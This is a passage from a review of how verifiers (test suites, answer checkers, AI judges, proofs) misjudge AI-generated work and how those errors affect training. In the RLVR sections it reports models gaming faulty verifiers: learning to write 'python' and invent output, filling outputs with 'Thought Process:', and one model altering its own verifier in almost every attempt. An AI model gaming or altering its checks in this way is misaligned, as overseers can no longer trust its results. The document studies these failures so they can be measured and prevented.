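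The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular patch, so the tests may not distinguish other correct patches from wrong ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for the code around the reference patch, including lines that earlier tests had not reached. It then wrote mutants, slightly altered versions of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant was wrong, and the system added tests to catch the wrong ones that still passed.

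Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 leading systems at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78 per cent). At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2 per cent). The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place.

One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five of the model's patches did not convert other values to text, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

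Tests aimed at unreached relevant lines raised the number of tasks with a rejected patch from 190 to 198, and tests aimed at mutants then raised it to 251. An earlier project, UTBoost, had also used a language model to write extra tests, but those tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The number of false acceptances an audit finds therefore depends heavily on how the auditors search for them.

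Gupta and Joshi describe another audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which an automated attacker repeatedly tried to find a wrong patch that passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4 per cent at the first attempt. These figures measure how many tasks have a gap that a persistent attacker can find, not the share of ordinary patches that pass by mistake.

### Tests tied to the reference patch

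A stricter test suite can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that depended on details of the reference patch, so a correct patch written differently could fail. They revised or removed those checks before calculating the results above. If they instead leave out the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 per cent.

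They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent, but this figure is the share of tasks with an over-specific test. The share of correct patches that such tests would reject could be higher or lower.

The developers' original tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

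In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests can run. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One set of tests covered three issues because the developers had fixed them all at once, but the task description included only one.

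The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. If all the unaudited tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed.

Models sometimes pass over-specific tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's release notes. A model may therefore pass such a test because it has seen the original change rather than because it can solve the problem.

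OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, classified 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). Both figures exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

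OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks overall are broken, but not all of these are unsolvable. The best models pass 80.3 per cent of the benchmark, so they must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that are too weak, and for others a model may guess or remember what the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* mentions a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

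### The SWE-Gym audit

SWE-Gym is a collection of similar tasks for training models with RLVR. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,265 of its tasks and counted only errors that could be reproduced by running code.

Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, looked for false rejections by comparing each condition in the tests with the task description. If either model suspected that a condition might reject a correct patch, each wrote an alternative patch that followed the description but differed from the reference patch on that point. The task counted as flawed if the tests rejected an alternative that the model considered a reasonable reading of the description. When the models disagreed, they reviewed each other's patches and debated the case.

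By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks whose conditions the models judged (55 per cent) had a test that rejected correct patches. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. In one task, the issue called for a warning that a feature would soon be removed, but the test required the original developers' exact sentence. In another, a small model failed all eight attempts with the original description, then succeeded in seven of eight after Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to it.

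Such flaws can easily make a task seem difficult when the test is at fault. In a sample of the original tasks, 74 per cent of those the small model never solved had a flawed test of this kind, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false acceptances among 1,854 different patches that had passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if both AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it had broken something that worked both before the change and with the reference patch. Even so, 26.1 per cent were wrong. The audit reached no conclusion on another 37.3 per cent. This method misses patches that break nothing but fail to fix the whole problem, so the true share could be higher.

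### Actions nobody asked for

AI agents that operate software can complete a task but also change something they should have left alone. In logic, the requirement that everything else stay the same is called the frame condition. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the verifiers of two agent benchmarks enforce this condition. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena consists of tasks in business software.

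Abrich planted errors in correct runs. The verifiers were good at detecting missing or wrong work. AppWorld's verifiers rejected all 168 runs with such errors, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the errors were harmless because the default value was already correct.

The verifiers were much worse at catching unrequested changes. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last change in 48 runs and confirmed that the verifier wrongly accepted six of them. All six contained duplicate entries and came from two of the 16 task templates. Another 33 passed, but in those the repetition added no recorded change. In WorkArena, a verifier that checked once at the end accepted all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

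These counts show that the gaps exist, but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss. Abrich designed the errors tested here after reading the verifiers' code, and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons gave no usable result.

A dose checker could have the same gap. If it confirms that the patient's record contains the right dose but doesn't count the entries, it will accept a record that lists the dose twice.

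### Answer checkers

Programs that mark mathematics answers have a simpler job than test suites, but they too make many false rejections. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured this without having to judge any answers, by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects one of these rewritten answers must be wrong. Changes that alter the meaning, such as adding one to a number, reveal false acceptances in the same way.

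Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers. The share of equivalent answers they accepted ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text normaliser | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-step checker (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | Could not read the answer, so gave no verdict |
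| Math-Verify, set for the typesetting language LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set for plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different results for 49.9 per cent of the answers. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93 per cent of the failures. These errors should be much easier to fix than problems with reading mathematical notation, which earlier work had identified as the cause.

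The three-step checker also systematically accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most one part in 10,000, so it rejects 101 in place of 100 but accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000. Xin found that it accepted 16 per cent of off-by-one answers overall, with none accepted below 10,000 and all accepted from 10,000 upwards.

Models rarely produce some of the forms in Xin's rewritings, so a checker that accepts 53.8 per cent of the rewritings rejects less than 46.2 per cent of a model's correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on real answers. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker made 10.4 per cent false rejections and no false acceptances. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct.

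### Defects found while building a benchmark

Researchers can also record verifier errors as they find them. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which AI agents revive old scientific software or rebuild industrial programs from specifications. They logged 28 defects in their own verifiers, all but one of which they had first blamed on the model. Of these 28 defects, 24 made the verifiers reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work.

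Some of the false rejections came from numerical tolerances that the specification's own prescribed method could not meet. Liu and colleagues found four of these by solving each case with that method. Agreement among models on a "wrong" answer revealed other defects. For example, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the stored reference, which turned out to include a scale factor missing from the specification. Such agreement is only a reason to investigate, however, because in another case four programs agreed with one another and the reference was right.

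One false acceptance came from a pass mark of 90 per cent. A program that had to translate 13 circuit designs could pass with 12, even when the remaining translation had been proved wrong. In the other, a 134-line program got full marks on a fluid simulation task without simulating anything. It used formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error as zero, and the verifier used that figure instead of recalculating the error.

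Researchers have less reason to investigate a pass than a failure, so the ratio of 24 to two doesn't show that false rejections are twelve times as common. Liu and colleagues had cited the fluid simulation as evidence of the models' ability, and withdrew that claim after discovering the error.

Verifiers can make far fewer errors on a narrower task. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models propose counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a small program for each statement checks them. One of the researchers, who has graduate training in the field, reviewed 177 verdicts and agreed with 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong acceptances could be as high as 7 per cent.

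### Why the rates are not comparable

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examined 33 studies and technical audits of this type but did not calculate an average error rate, because the rates are shares of different things. Some audits report the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which depends on the system that writes the patches as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If the system writes 800 correct patches out of 1,000, 840 pass and 40 of those are wrong, or about 5 per cent. If it writes only 200 correct patches, 360 pass and 160 of those are wrong, or about 44 per cent.

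| Audit | Error rate | Share of what | Selection | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 19.8% | Patches that had passed | 30 leading systems | Tests written by a model, inspected by the researchers |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | Tasks | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Software engineers |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% | Tasks | A filter's choice of 286 from 731 | AI agents with a researcher, or software engineers |
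| Zhang and colleagues, false rejections | 55% | Tasks | Usable tasks in SWE-Gym | Two AI models, with executed patches |
| Zhang and colleagues, false acceptances | 26.1% | Patches that had passed | One small model | Two AI models, with executed scripts |
| Xin | 4.8% to 46.2% | Rewritten correct answers | Rewritings that Xin chose | Nobody, since the verdict follows from the construction |

Auditors also disagree about what counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues treat a Django patch as wrong if it fails on a numeric password. Zhang and colleagues count a test as flawed if it requires behaviour that neither the issue nor the existing code implies. Under their rule, an auditor would first have to check whether Django's code shows that passwords can be numbers. The choice of standard can change the results greatly. On MBPP, another set of short problems, the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent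 of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong when inspected.

Many of the judges are AI models, which also make mistakes. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, weak tests were the software engineers' most common choice of main flaw in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the AI agents. The agents may therefore have missed more than half of the overly lenient tests.

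Running the code removes some of this uncertainty because it shows whether a patch fails a test, but Zhang and colleagues still relied on AI models to decide whether the patch was a reasonable solution. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 test conditions flagged by the models were suspect. Of 15 patches that the audit had classified as false acceptances, one researcher considered 10 wrong and the other 12. If those proportions held for all patches classified this way, the share of false acceptances would fall from 26.1 per cent to between 17 and 21 per cent, although 15 patches are too few for a precise correction.

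## Models and experiments: how a verifier's errors affect the AI it checks

The harm a verifier's errors cause depends on how developers use its verdicts. Some use them for selection, discarding every answer the verifier rejects and leaving the proposer unchanged. Others use them to train the proposer to produce more answers of the kind that pass.

### How much accepted work is correct

Suppose a proposer writes a correct program with probability p. The verifier accepts correct programs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then a share pa of all programs is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted program is correct is

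pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Take a test suite that passes every correct program and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and let three proposers write 10,000 programs each.

| How often the proposer is right | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 350 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by a/b, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19. Halving the false acceptances doubles this factor, and rejecting half of the correct programs halves it. The result still depends on the starting odds, which are low on the hard tasks where people most need a verifier.

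A stronger proposer doesn't always help, because its mistakes may be harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68 per cent of one model's wrong answers, but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, selection would raise the accuracy of a strong proposer only from 60 to 64 per cent.

### The ceiling on resampling

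In resampling, a developer keeps asking the model for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances set an upper limit on the accuracy of this method, which had once seemed an inexpensive way for weak models to match strong ones.

With unlimited attempts, some program eventually passes, and the formula above gives the probability that it is correct. More attempts at the same task cannot raise this probability, because every attempt has the same chance of producing a correct program and the same chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The proposer that is right 5 per cent of the time therefore cannot exceed 51 per cent accuracy, so it can never match a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on its first attempt.

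Stroebl and his co-authors tested this on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to decide which accepted programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Those models are now obsolete, but the argument applies to any proposer whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

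False rejections alone do not create a ceiling. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof but rejects half of the correct ones, the model needs about twice as many attempts and still ends with a correct proof. But if a verifier also accepts some wrong programs, false rejections lower the ceiling, because each time it rejects a correct program, the model tries again and may produce a wrong one that passes.

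### Why more attempts can reduce value

Extra attempts can even do harm. The model solves most easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of task. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and 42 per cent are hard. Each attempt has an 87 per cent chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13 per cent chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results.

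| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |

The middle columns are shares of all tasks. At the third attempt, 97 per cent of the open tasks are hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worth making. With no limit on attempts, the share of tasks with a correct program rises from 56 to 72 per cent, but the share with a wrong one rises from 11 to 28 per cent.

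Results on HumanEval were similar. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. In some model families, the share of false acceptances grew much more slowly with further attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

### How training uses a verdict

In RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

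For example, if two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The calculation uses only the verdicts, so a wrong answer that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one.

### Youden's index and the direction of learning

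Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.75. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J.

J is also the difference between the average reward of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to derive how training under GRPO changes the probability p that the model answers a question wrongly:

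dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace the right ones. A verifier that makes many errors but has a positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

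If a model never produces a correct answer to a question, p is 1 and stays there even with a perfect verifier. False rejections slow the last stage of learning in particular. Without them, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with them it falls only in proportion to 1/t.

Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Training ended before the noisy runs could catch up. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

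Other experiments with random errors broadly support the theory. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, and a model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct verdicts. At 50 per cent, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the final accuracy does depend on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

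### Errors that repeat

The theory assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. That chance may change during training, but at any moment every wrong answer to a given question must have the same chance of passing.

A test suite gives the same program the same result every time. The highest-temperature function that started from zero passed all three refrigerator tests, and it would pass them on every run. A false acceptance rate of 20 per cent can mean either that every wrong program passes one time in five or that a fifth of the wrong programs always pass and the rest never do.

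In the second case, a positive J at the start doesn't ensure that the wrong answers disappear. Suppose 50 per cent of a model's programs are correct, 10 per cent are wrong but always pass the test suite, and 40 per cent are wrong and always fail. The suite accepts every correct program and a fifth of the wrong ones, so J is 0.8. Training removes the programs that fail. If the other two groups grow in proportion, a sixth of the model's programs end up wrong. All of these wrong programs pass, so J has fallen to zero and the verdicts no longer distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

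In Rad and colleagues' model, training gradually concentrates on whichever correct answer was most common at the start. If the same mathematics applies to a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, a common mistake could displace a rarer correct answer.

### A preregistered experiment with real test suites

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang tested what repeated errors do in practice. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the method of analysis before seeing the results.

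Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, which average 3.1 per task, and the other for passing a separate, automatically generated set that averages 105.4 per task. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds, which set the random choices in each run. Zhang then tested both versions on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, using the larger test sets.

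The version with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the new tasks it was 0.20 points worse, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided in advance to accept any loss below 1.5. The weak tests had therefore inflated the training score without a detectable loss of ability.

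The extra tests can also be wrong, so a program that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones was not necessarily wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs on record and found that 47.57 per cent were truly wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, a different convention or a time limit. The share judged wrong had been 68.84 per cent under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang recognised more reasons to excuse a program. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the 95 per cent interval around the 47.57 per cent figure runs from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent. Even at the lower end, training had rewarded hundreds of wrong programs.

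The model does not seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. About 15 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests early in training, and the share was almost the same at the end. In 11.9 per cent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the model could have learned from these errors. But the mistakes were there before training. For nine of 11 persistent errors, the same wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted mistakes in untrained models as in trained ones. In the largest group of truly wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on one way to exploit the tests.

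Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of similar size. The truly wrong shares were 45.37 and 62.78 per cent, and the average loss on new tasks again stayed within the limit. Training these two models for 800 steps instead of 400 didn't make the problem grow either. The evidence for one of them is weak, because the test had a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of about four points.

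The 0.20-point result is less reassuring than it looks. Training improved the first model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the benefit. The average may also hide losses on particular tasks. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were weak, the version trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse, but one of the other models showed the opposite pattern. Zhang treats this question as open.

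### An error the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into a verifier and got much more damaging results. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check such sums exactly, so the researchers always knew the models' true accuracy despite the faulty verifier.

| Error built into the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after training | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B after training |
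|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

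Before training, the models were right 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of the time, so the "python" error made both far less accurate. This contradicts the prediction from J. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its J could not fall below zero, and at J = 0 the theory predicts no systematic change.

The theory fails here because a model cannot produce right answers at will. Training strengthens the ways of answering that pass more often. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers contain "python" and are all wrong, while the other 90 per cent work through the sum and are right 22 per cent of the time. The verifier passes every "python" answer but only the correct answers among the rest, so training favours "python". In the experiment, the model learned to write something like a Python program and then invent its output.

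With "Certainly", the model only added the word before its usual working, which was mostly correct. Once nearly every answer contained the word and passed, the model had nothing more to learn from, so its accuracy stopped rising but didn't collapse.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage using a perfect verifier, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive average means those answers tend to be better than the rest. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers, and these three triggers show the main patterns.

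| Phrase the verifier always accepted | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions and gave no answer. Answers containing "Let me verify" also tended to be worse, but the phrase was too rare at the start for training to make it more common.

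A verifier that makes fewer errors can still harm training more. When the researchers had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer false acceptances at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but training ended with a worse result. They suggest that the one-sided errors taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

False rejections did much less harm, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every correct answer in English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words, which confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

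The same error can be harmless to another model. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never triggered the error and learned normally. Models also did not exploit the error when the trigger worked only half the time, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier.

### Why the experiments disagree

In their review, Gupta and Joshi offer an explanation for these apparently conflicting results. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and that the most important factor is whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

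A weak MBPP test suite always accepts particular wrong programs for one task. A model that writes such a program gets a reward, but the same program is no use for the next task. The error in the arithmetic experiment was just as consistent, but one word made any answer to any question pass, so the model could learn a habit that earned a reward on every question.

A dose checker could have either kind of error, as well as random ones. If its scale sometimes read too high and sometimes too low, that would mostly slow training. If its limit for one drug were set too high, training would reward overdoses of that drug. If the checker took the patient's weight from the AI model's own summary, the model could get any dose accepted by overstating the weight, and training would reward it for doing so with every drug.

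Errors that a model can trigger also occur in verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to accept answers beginning with phrases typical of reasoning. After a model was trained on this judge's verdicts, 94 per cent of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The risk is greatest when the model can alter the verifier. One small model altered its verifier in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems.

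In a less dramatic case, researchers replaced correct answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10 per cent of the keys lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The model could not exploit these errors with a general trick, but they didn't average out as random errors would.

The explanation fits the evidence well, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. To predict the effect of an error, a developer has to know which answers trigger it and whether the model will ever write them. Egashira and colleagues knew the triggers because they had chosen them, but nobody has a complete list of the triggers for a real test suite or an AI judge.

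### Small models and short runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. The main models in the arithmetic experiment had 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same patterns in that experiment, but it trained for only 250 steps instead of 500. Gupta and Joshi found that the models trained in the 58 studies they reviewed rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and that most tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of verifiers for agents.

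The studies also depend heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, and at least one Qwen model behaves oddly. Random rewards, which have a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a common mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their opening parts.

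Egashira and colleagues showed that a trigger can ruin training, and that remains true even if larger models respond differently to a particular trigger. Zhang's finding that the model did not exploit weak tests is less likely to carry over to larger models and longer tasks. A more capable model may find exploits that a small one cannot, and a long task gives it more ways to pass without doing the work.

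A verifier's error rate can also change as the model learns. In the arithmetic experiment, the verifier that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, although its rules had not changed. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and end of training.

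## Bug studies: what still goes wrong when proofs replace tests

Unlike a test suite, a machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification describes. Programmers write the specification in a formal language, and they or an automatic tool construct a proof that the program meets it. Another program then checks every step of the proof.

In the hospital, the programmers could try to prove that the dose checker never accepts a dose above the patient's weight times the limit in the table, or half of that for patients with poor kidney function. The proof would fail for the program that skipped the halving, so they would find the bug even if nobody had thought to test a patient with kidney disease.

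The proof doesn't examine several other things, which engineers together call the trusted computing base. If the specification omits the kidney rule, a program that doesn't halve the dose still passes. The programmers may assume that messages from the scale always arrive whole, but a real network doesn't guarantee this. The parser may misread an entry in the dose table, the compiler may translate a correct program into wrong machine code, and the computer may miscalculate. The proof checker may also accept an invalid proof.

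### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the systems while a tool duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes.

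| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program repeated the condition it depended on, so it could never fail |

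The study found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of searching. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems in the same field included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. According to the study, a proved component goes wrong only if a programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it, while in the shim layer the programmer's mistake is enough to cause a bug.

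Several shim bugs came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithms assume a network that neither loses nor duplicates messages, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can do both. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to the network Chapar used. A proof about a braking car has the same problem if it assumes a sensor unlike the one in the car.

One crash even occurred in code generated from the proved part of Verdi. A function called itself once for each missing entry in a log, so it ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not its use of memory.

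The most damaging tool failure resulted from two bugs. IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build program read the first message, which listed no errors, but ignored the next one, which reported the crash. It therefore accepted any program, including programs that contained false assertions. The critical tool bugs were all outside the components that reason about proofs.

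Fonseca and colleagues disagreed with IronFleet's developers about one of the specification bugs. The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had already known this and that their definition of correctness did not require the protection. Even under that definition, a hospital could not have relied on the proof to prevent a repeated order for morphine.

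The study covers three prototypes and excludes the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. Nobody knows how many bugs it missed. In a message to a mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects to the favourable comparison of verified systems with unverified ones. He would compare proof with other techniques and ask which produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues did not measure costs, and they warn readers not to compare the bug counts directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

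### A verified compiler under random testing

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared verified and ordinary software more directly by testing both in the same way. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that have only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the others was probably wrong.

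"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found in 11 compilers over three years. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. This included CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct.

The researchers found six silent errors in CompCert, all in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not yet cover. In one, CompCert mistranslated a comparison of −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1, so the compiled program reported that −1 was not smaller. After these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the rules for converting between types of number.

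Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate instructions with numbers over that limit. The assembler, a later program in the chain, rejected them.

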